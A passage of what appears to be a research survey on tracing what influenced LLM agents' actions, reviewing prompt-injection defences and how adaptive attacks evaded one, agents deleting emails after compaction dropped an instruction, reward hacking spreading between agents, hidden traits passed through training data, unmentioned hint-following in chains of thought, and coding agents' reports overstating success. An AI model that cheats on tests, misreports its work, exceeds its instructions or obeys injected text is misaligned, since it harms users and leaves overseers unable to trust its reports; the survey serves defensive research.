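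Whatever the model writes takes the combined label of everything in its context window. This is the sound rule from information flow theory, and it has the same tendency to over-mark. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy, such as allowing payments only from a trusted context. Such policies cut the share of banking tasks a simple agent completed from 98.8% to 37.5%, because reading almost anything made its context untrusted.

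FIDES recovers some of this loss by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the actions. The planner receives only a variable name, which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If the plan depends on the contents, a separate model with no tools can read the text and return an answer. The design can limit that answer to yes or no, so the hidden text can influence the plan by only one bit. With policies in force, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks. It also did better than the simple agent on office and Slack tasks, but worse on travel tasks.

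These tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted attacks. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its policies. They labeled as untrusted every data field that the benchmark used for an attack. A firm would have to decide which fields to distrust without a list of the ones attackers would use.

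FIDES therefore blocks an action because of what *could* have influenced it, and doesn't try to identify what did. Many of the baseline's 94 false alarms on TaintBench would be reasonable decisions for such a system, since untrusted text had entered the context. Its misses are harder to explain, because under Costa and colleagues' rules, a call that a model makes after reading an untrusted search result is itself untrusted, so a policy that requires trusted calls would have blocked the transfer to the outside address. Cai and colleagues' version looks for known paths from sources to sinks, and it flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks. This adaptation probably explains part of the gap between 0.928 and 0.522. On two older benchmarks, which label unsafe actions rather than influence, the two systems scored within 0.001 of each other.

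### Running the agent again

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) actually reruns the agent's step, whereas NeuroTaint predicts the result of a rerun. It is based on the principle that an agent may use facts from outside content for a user's task but should not follow commands in it. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard runs that step again with the same earlier actions but a rewritten version of all the outside content. The rewrite turns code-like structures into prose and commands into descriptions of those commands. For example, an order to send a report becomes a third-person statement that the text calls for sending a report.

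If the rerun produces the same call, AttriGuard allows it. If the rerun chooses the same tool with different arguments, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request. If the rerun doesn't use the tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. The rerun keeps the earlier actions fixed because the two runs would otherwise soon diverge for reasons unrelated to the content.

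He and colleagues tested this on 92 AgentDojo tasks and 882 task-attack pairs, using four models and four standard ways of wording the attack. No attack succeeded. The method needs one extra agent run per step, which roughly doubles the tokens used, and it caused false alarms on long tasks. On travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, the share that Llama 3.3 completed fell by about 20%.

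Attackers who knew the defence and had 200 attempts per case succeeded in 6.6% of 61 cases with Gemini 2.5 and 9.8% with Llama 3.3. All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a certain website, and the attacker's text mentioned that the site had more information. Rewriting preserves facts, so the address remained in the rerun and the agent visited the site again. The planted text had clearly influenced the visit, since the agent was unlikely to find the address otherwise, but the test could not detect influence that took the form of a helpful fact.

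An outside group, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), found a related difficulty in *Influence Is Not Authority*. They constructed 24 cases in which a user authorises an action, such as a transfer to Alice, and compared them with unauthorised versions, such as a transfer to Mallory. AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers supplied the actions themselves, so these figures don't predict how often AttriGuard would fail in use. In their live test on 14 tasks, AttriGuard reduced the rate of unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9% when outside text conflicted with the user's request.

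Ahad and colleagues also studied a score calculated by removing one source at a time and comparing the user's influence on an action with that of outside content. When they moved a needed detail, such as Alice's account number, from the user's request to the result of a legitimate lookup, the score shifted towards "attack" in all 24 cases, though the action was identical. The score measured influence correctly, because the lookup now supplied a detail that the action needed, but it is a mistake to treat that influence as a sign that nobody authorised the payment.

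### Checking reasons and matching sentences

ProvenanceGuard avoids this error because it does not try to identify causes. She, Liang and Kang designed it to check whether the context justifies a proposed call (*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, 2026). It runs the check in three stages and blocks the call as soon as one fails.

1. Does the tool suit the subtask that the agent is working on?
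2. Can each argument be derived from the user's request or an earlier tool result? For example, $1,700 follows from two months' rent at $850. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.
3. Does the context leave only one reasonable action? The model that answers this doesn't see the proposed call, so it can't simply rationalise it.

She and colleagues compared this with asking a model directly whether a call was misaligned, averaging results over 11 models. On 148 faulty runs from Agent-SafetyBench, most of which involved vague requests, the share of faults missed fell from 44.3% to 2.1%. On 62 faulty runs from WorkBench, a set of office tasks, it fell from 32.4% to 18.7%. The rate of interventions in successful WorkBench runs also fell, from 31.2% to 13.0%. On 34 correct runs from Agent-SafetyBench, the intervention rate rose from 10.9% to 14.5%,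 but the sample is too small to show whether the increase is real.

The benchmarks did not record the agents' plans, so She and colleagues had GPT-5 infer each subtask after seeing the agent's proposed call. This may make the first stage too easy, because a plan inferred from an action will tend to fit it. The second stage would also accept the payment to account 2207, even if an intruder had put that number on Harlow's page, because the page is an earlier tool result. She and colleagues designed the system for honest mistakes and exclude attacks from its scope.

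*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026), from the computer maker Lenovo, traces output one sentence at a time. For each sentence, the method finds the best-matching passage in each input document, compares the passage's embedding with the sentence's, and credits the closest document. If the similarity is 0.72, it assigns 72% of the sentence to that document and the remaining 28% to the model's own knowledge.

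The test material came from ten Chinese questions with web pages and answers, 71 sentences in all. The method identified the right type of source (user, web or model) for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on which of three models wrote the answer. In longer sessions, it was right for 55% to 63%. Comparing each sentence with every input sentence was less accurate, at 41% to 57%. A web page may have thousands of sentences and a user's question only two or three, so the best match is often on the web page by chance.

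LMLineage measures how closely output sentences resemble input sentences, although Hou and colleagues present it as a way to find which inputs *caused* which outputs. A model can write a sentence from its training that happens to match a page, and it can follow an instruction without repeating a word of it. The scoring also has a problem, because the labels describe one model's answers, while the scores of 66% to 79% are for answers that three other models gave to the same questions.

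### What counted as the right answer

| System | What it estimates | Standard of correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NeuroTaint | Whether a source influenced a sink | The influence intended in each scenario's design |
| FIDES | Whether policy permits a call | Whether the benchmark's attack or task succeeded |
| AttriGuard | Whether a call depends on commands in outside content | Whether the benchmark's attack or task succeeded |
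| ProvenanceGuard | Whether the context justifies a call | Two researchers' judgements, and WorkBench's expected actions |
| LMLineage | Which input a sentence came from | Labels that a language model proposed and a person reviewed |

None of these evaluations compares a system's verdicts with influence measured by repeated replay. This matters on TaintBench, where NeuroTaint's recall drops from 0.935 to 0.547 when a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, runs the agent. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model stops some attacks before they reach the sink. But TaintBench still labels a scenario as a real influence if it was designed to be one, so a failed attack that NeuroTaint doesn't flag counts as a miss.

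Three of the groups also prepared their own test data. Cai et al. wrote TaintBench, and two of them reviewed its labels. She et al. annotated the Agent-SafetyBench runs, and Hou et al. assembled the Chinese questions. They did so because no suitable benchmark existed, but a benchmark made by a method's developers tends to contain the cases the method was designed for. AttriGuard and FIDES used a benchmark from another group, though He et al. removed 62 attack cases they considered out of scope.

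All the trackers also depend on having the relevant inputs. If one is missing, such as the clerk's side-panel remark in the invoice example, they can give a confident wrong answer. NeuroTaint would have no source to remove. AttriGuard would leave the remark unchanged in both runs, so a call that depended on it would occur in both and appear to follow from the user's request. LMLineage would attribute any unmatched content to the model's own knowledge.

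### Causes that back each other up

Removing one input at a time can fail even when the log is complete and every rerun is accurate. Suppose the payables agent reads on a web page and in a note in its memory that payments under €20,000 no longer need a phone check, and either source alone is enough to persuade it. The agent then pays an invoice without phoning. The engineers replay the step 200 times under each condition.

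| Instruction removed | Payments without a phone call in 200 runs | Probability | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 190 | 0.95 | – |
| The one on the web page | 190 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| The one in the note | 190 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Both | 10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Neither instruction seems to matter when tested separately, although together they account for nearly all of the agent's behaviour. NeuroTaint would probably miss them. The payment order contains none of their text, so the content search finds nothing. The second model then assesses the sources one at a time and, if it is correct, predicts both times that the agent would have paid without that source. Cai and colleagues provide for two sources that cause an action only in combination, but in that case removing either one would stop the action. None of TaintBench's scenario families tests for redundant causes.

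A natural response is to remove inputs in groups. AttriGuard already does something similar by weakening all outside content at once. It could catch the unchecked payment if it treats the remembered note as outside content, but it could not show the engineers which text was responsible. Finding that text takes more runs, and how many depends on the search method. With 40 candidate inputs and 200 runs per condition, the numbers of runs are as follows.

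| Search | Conditions | Runs | Finds the two instructions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove all 40 together | 2 | 400 | Detects an effect but not its source |
| Remove each input | 41 | 8,200 | No |
| Remove each input and each pair | 821 | 164,200 | Yes |
| Try every combination | About 1.1 trillion | About 220 trillion | Yes |
| Repeated halving | 16 | 3,200 | Yes, if either is enough alone |

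In repeated halving, the engineers keep only half of the candidates and see whether the agent still skips the call. If it does, they divide that half again. Otherwise, they turn to the other half. After six steps, they have found one of the two instructions. They remove it, restore everything else, and search again for the second. The remaining four conditions check the behaviour with all the candidates, with none, and after each discovery.

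This takes fewer runs than testing the inputs individually, but it assumes that one input is enough to produce the behaviour. In the original invoice run, the payment usually needed both the remembered note and Harlow's page. If the search put these in different halves of the candidates, neither half might lead to the payment, and the search could not continue. Testing every pair avoids this assumption but fails against three redundant instructions, since removing any two leaves one in place. Testing every group of three as well would take another 9,880 conditions, or almost two million runs, while an attacker can add a third copy of an instruction with almost no effort.

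Group removal can also mislead if one of the copies is missing from the log. Suppose the clerk had also typed the instruction into the side panel, which is not logged. The engineers build their replays from the log, so the replays would omit the clerk's copy. Removing the instruction from both the web page and the note would restore the phone call in the replay, and the engineers would conclude that deleting both would have prevented the unchecked payment. But in the actual run, the clerk's copy alone would have been enough to cause it.

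## Experiments on influences from outside the logged session

The clerk's remark reached the payables agent during the run, so one more line of logging code would have captured it. Other influences start outside the run, in another user's session, in a history that the harness has already discarded, in the model's training, or on the server that computes its output. Researchers have reproduced several of these under controlled conditions without an attacker. Because they knew the cause in each case, we can work out which log entry would have shown it.

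### Other users' notes in a shared memory

One agent often serves a whole team and keeps a shared memory so that it can reuse earlier work. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a rule that one user set for a particular purpose stays in that memory. One of the test systems writes database queries about hospital patients. It saves each question with the code that answered it and retrieves similar records later. In one case, a user asks for the five most frequent lab tests and adds that, for a clinical dashboard, microbiology cultures count as lab tests. A later user asks for the same list without mentioning cultures, and the result includes them.

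Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions, paired each with up to three later tasks that the GPT-4o agent completed correctly without the convention, and ran every pair three times. The convention changed the later result in 60% of runs on one hospital database, 71% on another, and 57% on a simulated Slack workspace. On one of the databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers with no error message, so the user had no reason to look for a cause. The researchers chose conventions and tasks that would conflict, so these rates don't show how often such conflicts arise in an ordinary office. The problem is probably not limited to GPT-4o, because *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports contamination across sessions in all 20 models it tested, at rates from 20% to 100%.

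Even if a log of the later session included the full retrieved record, it wouldn't show that another user wrote the rule or that the rule was meant for one dashboard, unless the memory stored those details with the record. Cleaning the memory can make the cause even harder to find. Yang and colleagues had a model remove user-specific conventions from each entry before saving it. This cut the rate on Slack from 57% to 6%, but only to 41% and 33% on the hospital databases, because the cleaning left the saved code unchanged. A rounding rule could survive as a function call after its description was removed, and a search for the rule's wording would then find nothing.

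Agents do not always use what they retrieve. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled 763 logins from 99 simulated users in one memory. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, the top five retrieved notes included another user's credentials. Yet one agent used those credentials in 0 of 60 runs with one style of note and 3 of 60 with another. If a tracker marked every action after such a retrieval, almost all of its alarms would be false.

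Next, So and colleagues replaced the user's login for one app with another user's and presented it as the user's own record. Each of the seven agents tested acted in the wrong account in 28 to 33 of its 35 runs and changed the account's contents in 4 to 15. In a variant where a tag named the account's owner, one agent bought earbuds with the owner's saved card and passed all nine of the task's checks.

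A list of successful tool calls would show an apparently routine login and purchase. To reveal the mistake, the log needs to record both the account behind each call and the person who made the request. To get this information, So and colleagues decoded the session token in every call.

Naming the owner within the sentence of the stored note cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs, while a tag at the end of the line helped only some models. Naming the wrong owner brought most of the misuse back. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, also found agents that applied other users' preferences despite source labels and instructions not to.

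### Instructions lost in compaction

When a session nears the context window limit, the harness usually has a model summarise the history and then continues from the summary. This is called compaction. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, whatever the summary omits does not reach the model for the rest of the session.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that wrote the provenance survey, tested this with an email agent. They asked it to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

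Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the instruction. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted it (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 whose summaries included it (8%). These groups may have differed in other ways, so a further test that used the same summaries and mailbox is more informative. Restating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, which may help explain why restating the instruction didn't prevent every violation.

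Hou and colleagues mention a publicly reported case in which an assistant deleted business emails after compaction removed an instruction not to, and there was no objective way to tell what had been lost. Suppose the log held an accurate copy of the complete context window from the moment the assistant deleted the emails, including the summary, the message to continue and the contents of the mailbox. The log would still lack the removed instruction. Counterfactual replay that removes one input at a time couldn't find it, because that method tests only the inputs that are present. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the compacted context alone. An investigator needs the earlier history, the summary, and an entry recording that the summary replaced the history.

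Estimates of how many instructions survive compaction vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens and found that the summaries kept 17% of the instructions on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that 81% of 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions survived the next compaction.

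Part of the difference comes from what each group counted. Salle and colleagues included descriptions of what to build. The summaries omitted only 6% of those, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues studied only instructions about how to carry out a task. They also placed most of these instructions only once, at the start of an artificially assembled history, and used mainly open models to write the summaries. For coding work like that in the real sessions, a loss of about one in three such instructions per compaction is probably the better estimate.

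Losses also accumulate, because each new summary is based on the previous one. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, Salle and colleagues found that the first summary omitted an average of 0.9 rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. The number of omitted rules also varied widely by model, averaging 2.7 in summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.5 in those by Claude Opus 4.6.

However, cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't have started it. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have led to the omissions, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to repeat it in a summary. The evidence that compaction removes instructions is therefore stronger than the evidence that this changes what agents do. Wang and colleagues provide evidence of a change in behavior from the email test and a set of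 questions with two possible answers. After compaction, models chose the compliant answer about 54% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. This rose to 93–96% when a separate program collected the user's instructions and added them to the summary.

Long-term memory has a similar weakness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that memory systems kept claims but dropped the limits on using them when condensing notes, in 48 of 49 combinations of system and model. A note that Harlow's new account number came from an unverified email could become a plain statement of the number, and a log of the later session would show only that statement.

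### Cheating learned from teammates

Agents that work in teams often read each other's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether they adopt each other's misconduct. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could also open a file of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

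The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated if the file contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work. Teammates' behaviour determined who saw a cheat in that experiment, so the two groups may not be fully comparable. Vaid therefore ran another experiment with the number of accepted cheats fixed in advance.

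| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the file | Cheated with one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Luna's cheating rate was already high without an example, apparently because one sentence in the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. Of 68 lone agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and were not given the sentence.

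The example seems to affect agents in two ways. Its label suggests that cheating is allowed, and its code shows a method that works. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

The effect was not universal, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But cheating spread on only one of the two problems Vaid used, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the other.

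A thorough log would show that an agent opened the file and what the file contained. But it would have no field to mark the word "accepted" as the reason the agent cheated, and it would list honest submissions in the same way. Matching the text might not help either, because every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own code. An investigator would have to change the label and rerun the agent, which is essentially what Vaid did.

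What an agent sees during one task can also influence its behavior on the next. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second file was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first file had also been empty. If an operator kept a separate log for each task, the second log would show an empty file followed by a cheat, and the likely cause would be in the first log. When a fresh agent received only the earlier agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% against 32%), so the influence seems to have depended on the conversation itself.

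### Traits passed on through training data

Developers often train one model on text generated by another. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that this can pass on traits with no apparent connection to the text. They made a "teacher" model prefer owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students mentioned owls over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without the owl-loving teacher. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way.

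Filtering the data does not reliably prevent this. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes eight new training tasks in which a keyword filter and GPT-4.1 both screened the data for references to the trait. Students acquired an animal preference in all eight.

The filters fail because they examine one item at a time, while the trait probably lies in small tendencies across the whole dataset. Suppose liking owls makes the teacher choose the number 347 1.2% of the time instead of 1.0%. The unbiased model could have generated any of the sequences, so no single one is suspicious. An auditor with a large enough sample from the unbiased model might notice the excess but would have no reason to associate 347 with owls.

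That association also seems to depend on the student model. Cloud and colleagues observed the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences in both directions between OLMo and Qwen and found no transfer. In four of the six cases, the student chose the animal less often than before training, and in the other two the rate rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. A dataset can therefore be harmless for one model and pass on a trait to another, so inspecting the data alone cannot show whether a particular model will pick up the trait.

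The log of a later run would identify the student model, and a full training record might include every number sequence, but neither would reveal the preference. It would be more useful to record the teacher's identity, its base model, and any instructions it had while generating the data, though an auditor could use these only to decide which traits to test for. The teacher also may not have written any of the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) passed on a trait through the scores that a judge model gave to a student's answers, so the record would need to identify the judge as well.

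Later papers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights. It also notes that Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in models trained through OpenAI's service, whose training method is not public. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls the effect brittle and reports that its strength varies considerably between traits. Kim and Choi's method likewise worked for some pairs of traits and some student models but not others.

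Other results suggest the effect could reach further than the first experiments implied. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) finds that a trait can fade slowly over successive generations of models, and cites work in which ordinary prose, unlike numbers, carried a trait between different architectures. Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026 notes that the mechanism is still unclear and that the traits tested were simple. It is not known whether a habit such as paying suppliers without phoning first would spread this way.

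### Other requests in the same batch

Even a log with the exact context window and weights may not determine the output. The same input sometimes produces different text even at temperature zero, when a model always picks the token with the highest score. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) recounts a 2025 explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the processor adds numbers.

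The order in which numbers are added can change the result because computers round after each step. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. But if the two small numbers are added first, the sum is 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. In a language model these differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which token ranks first, and the model then generates every later token from different preceding text.

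In such a case, other customers' requests change the probability of a token from 1 to 0, the largest influence possible under the definition in the first section. The change depends on how those requests affect the size and shape of the batch, not on what they say. At higher temperatures the effect is less abrupt. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of processor and found negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8, so the most exposed decisions are those where no token was close to certain.

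Engineers can fix this by rewriting the low-level routines so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), servers with such routines have produced identical outputs across repeated runs, though with some drawbacks. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that SGLang, a program for running language models, includes this option but operators must turn it on. The paper also examines a related cause, the server's reuse of stored calculations for the beginning of a prompt, which can change the output even when each request runs alone.

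Logs rarely contain the batch details an investigator would need. OpenAI lets customers set a seed, which controls random sampling, and returns a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes on its side. Neither the seed nor the fingerprint identifies the batch. The provider could record the batch's size and the routines used to process it, but customers cannot observe either.

### Strength and realism of the evidence

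The table ranks the five influences by overall support, which reflects how firmly researchers have established each effect and how closely the tests resemble ordinary use.

| Influence | Evidence for the effect | Realism of the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch effects | Very strong: a known mechanism and a fix that removes it | High: also observed in production |
| Compaction | Strong for lost instructions, moderate for changed actions | High for the losses, which include real sessions |
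| Teammates' cheating | Strong: large controlled experiments on several models | Moderate: faulty coding tests, mostly planted cheats |
| Other users' notes | Strong where notes conflict, weak for credentials in ordinary retrieval | Moderate: simulated users and selected conflicts |
| Subliminal learning | Strong between copies of one model, disputed elsewhere | Low: simple traits implanted on purpose |

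Vaid's experiments are the most carefully designed of the five, with preregistered predictions and conditions that differ by a single label. They rank below compaction because every task contained a test that code could not pass without cheating, and it isn't known how often real teams of agents face that situation. Subliminal learning ranks last mainly because realistic tests of it are lacking, though models are commonly trained on the output of related ones.

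Ranking these influences by potential harm would give a different order. Batch effects are the best established, but they mostly decide near-ties and don't push an agent in any particular direction, as a lost instruction does. If compaction removes the payables agent's rule about confirming new accounts by phone, the agent makes every later payment in that session without the rule, and the log entry for each payment looks complete.

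## Comparisons of what systems declare with what they used

Agents and the companies that sell them often declare where an action or answer came from. An agent may fill in a "reason" field when it makes a payment, a chatbot may list its sources, and a vendor may promise an audit log of every file its assistant opens. To check such a declaration, someone must either compare it with an independent record or plant an influence and see whether the declaration includes it.

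Suppose the payables agent gives "new account confirmed on supplier's website" as its reason for paying account 2207. An auditor who compares this with the log finds two more inputs, the remembered note and the comment in the tracker, and the replays showed that both mattered. The stated reason therefore omits at least two influences. It also omits the clerk's remark about phone checks, but the comparison can't reveal that, because the remark isn't in the log either. Comparisons like this therefore give only a lower bound on omissions.

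### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether the chain of thought includes what affected the answer, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models this way, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it had shown it could answer, and put a wrong answer beside each question in a tag that looked like metadata.

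A model sometimes picks the planted option without any hint, so the researchers also measured how often that happened and subtracted it:

*Δ = (rate of choosing the planted option without mentioning the hint) − (rate of choosing it when there is no hint)*

Suppose a model picks the planted option for 3 of the 60 questions without the hint and for 27 with it, and mentions the hint in 9 of those 27. In the other 18, it picks the planted option without mentioning the hint, so Δ is 18/60 − 3/60 = 0.25. This is counterfactual replay with a single known input. It shows that about 15 answers changed because of a hint the model didn't mention, but not which 15 of the 18.

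All eleven models followed the hints to some extent. Δ ranged from 0.03 for two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3, to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. The models that followed hints most often were not the ones that most often failed to mention them.

Dhoot and colleagues then replaced the planted answer with a rule the model had to work out, such as an arithmetic expression whose result pointed to the wrong option. Most models scored close to zero on this version, and GPT-5.5 fell to 0.05. Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hints but almost always mentioned them. The models may be unable to do the calculation without writing it down, or they may be less likely to follow a hint once they have to reason about it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

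The result is encouraging for monitoring models for complicated plots, but less so for tracking provenance, because most of the influences on the invoice payment resemble the simple hints. A model needs no calculation to follow a remark that nothing under €20,000 needs a phone check, so it could act on the remark without writing about it.

The figures for commercial models should be read with some caution, because the developers of the newest ones generally release only a summary of the chain of thought. Some of what GPT-5.5 appears to omit may be in its full chain of thought.

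Models leave out influences when they explain decisions, as well as in artificial tests such as exam questions with planted answers. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports tests in which researchers edited the material behind a decision, such as whether to halt a deployment, and read the models' rationales. When the researchers removed a cost, 97% to 100% of rationales mentioned it. When they changed how a report was framed, between half and four-fifths of the selected decisions flipped, but only 20% to 68% of rationales mentioned the framing. Part of the difference may be that a number is easier to name than a change of wording.

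### Earlier tests and the problem of counting

The hint test became widely known in 2025, when Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic describes the test as a check on whether a model "admitted" using a hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time and R1 39%.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which mentioned the hints that had swayed them at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models mentioned a user's suggested answer in 53.9% of the cases where it had swayed them, but mentioned hints that appealed to consistency in only 35.5%.

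Young also searched for keywords that refer to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. An operator who saves an agent's answers and discards its reasoning would lose most of these mentions. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), answers almost never mentioned an influence that the reasoning omitted.

All these percentages depend on what counts as a mention. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A response may mention a hint early and then give other reasons for the hinted answer, and reasonable judges can disagree about whether that counts. The finding that models often omit influences is much more reliable than any single rate.

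### Influences that arrive through tools

Agents get much of their outside text from tools, not from the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether the source of the text affects what the reasoning includes. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. For answers that matched the user's views, the researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

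All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the evidence came through a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Answers that matched the user's views with no stated decision were 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tool results, as a share of all analysed answers.

Each issue had two sides, so some of these answers may have matched the user's views by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the evidence, but they couldn't eliminate it. Answers matched the user's views 58% of the time when the user's message stated them plainly, and 43% when the model had to infer them from a tool result. If models paid less attention to tool results, more of the matches there would be due to chance, and the model would have no decision to state in those cases, which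 could explain part of the gap.

Gema and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less likely to acknowledge evidence in the user's message.

### Why a "reason" field is testimony

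As with any declared link, the harness can observe that the model generated the text in a "reason" field, but not whether the stated reason led to the action. The field is therefore only the model's own claim, even if it appears in the log between timestamps that the harness recorded itself.

Asking the agent afterwards what influenced it is no better. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers asked models to explain answers that a hint had influenced. Models without special training almost never named the hint. Training models to explain their behaviour helped one with 397 billion parameters but not one with 8 billion.

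Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model runs many processes in parallel, so any short account of its computation has to be selective. They recommend additional tests, such as corrupting the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

Their objection matters a good deal to anyone judging whether a model is deceptive, but less to an auditor, who needs to know what caused the payment. If the stated reason omits the clerk's remark, the auditor will miss it whether the omission was deceptive or selective.

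### Coding agents' reports on their own work

A coding agent usually ends a task with a report of what it did, and many developers read little else. The harness records each command and file change, so researchers can check the report against those records. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one that tested shared memories) examined 435 such reports from real sessions. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported.

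In a separate set of 339 false or unsupported claims, 69% overstated success. One agent told a developer that its change ensured certain database tables existed. The agent had made the edit, but the new routine discarded every instruction to create a table, and the developer found out when the same error came back. The 37% figure is probably low, since Yang and colleagues did not count claims they could neither confirm nor contradict from the records.

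Agents' final reports also leave out most of their actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) used the same collection of sessions to match the claims in agents' final messages to their logged actions. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. This figure overstates the omissions somewhat, because the method matches each claim to at most one action. If an agent reads twelve configuration files and writes that it read the configuration files, eleven of those reads count as omitted.

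A good summary should leave out routine steps, so a low share is not in itself a fault. It is more worrying that the messages resembled the agent's original plan more closely as the work departed from it. The messages are therefore most likely to mislead readers about sessions where something unexpected happened.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims but abandoned the measure. They checked 99 claims by hand and judged that the log supported 36 of them, while the language model they had used as a judge accepted 66. An automatic comparison with an accurate log can still be wrong if the program accepts claims that the log doesn't support.

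Outright false reports may be uncommon in simpler tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small repositories, each with a shortcut that looked like finished work. Most of the 14 agent configurations took the shortcut and reported the job as done in none of their 12 runs, and the two worst did so in two runs each.

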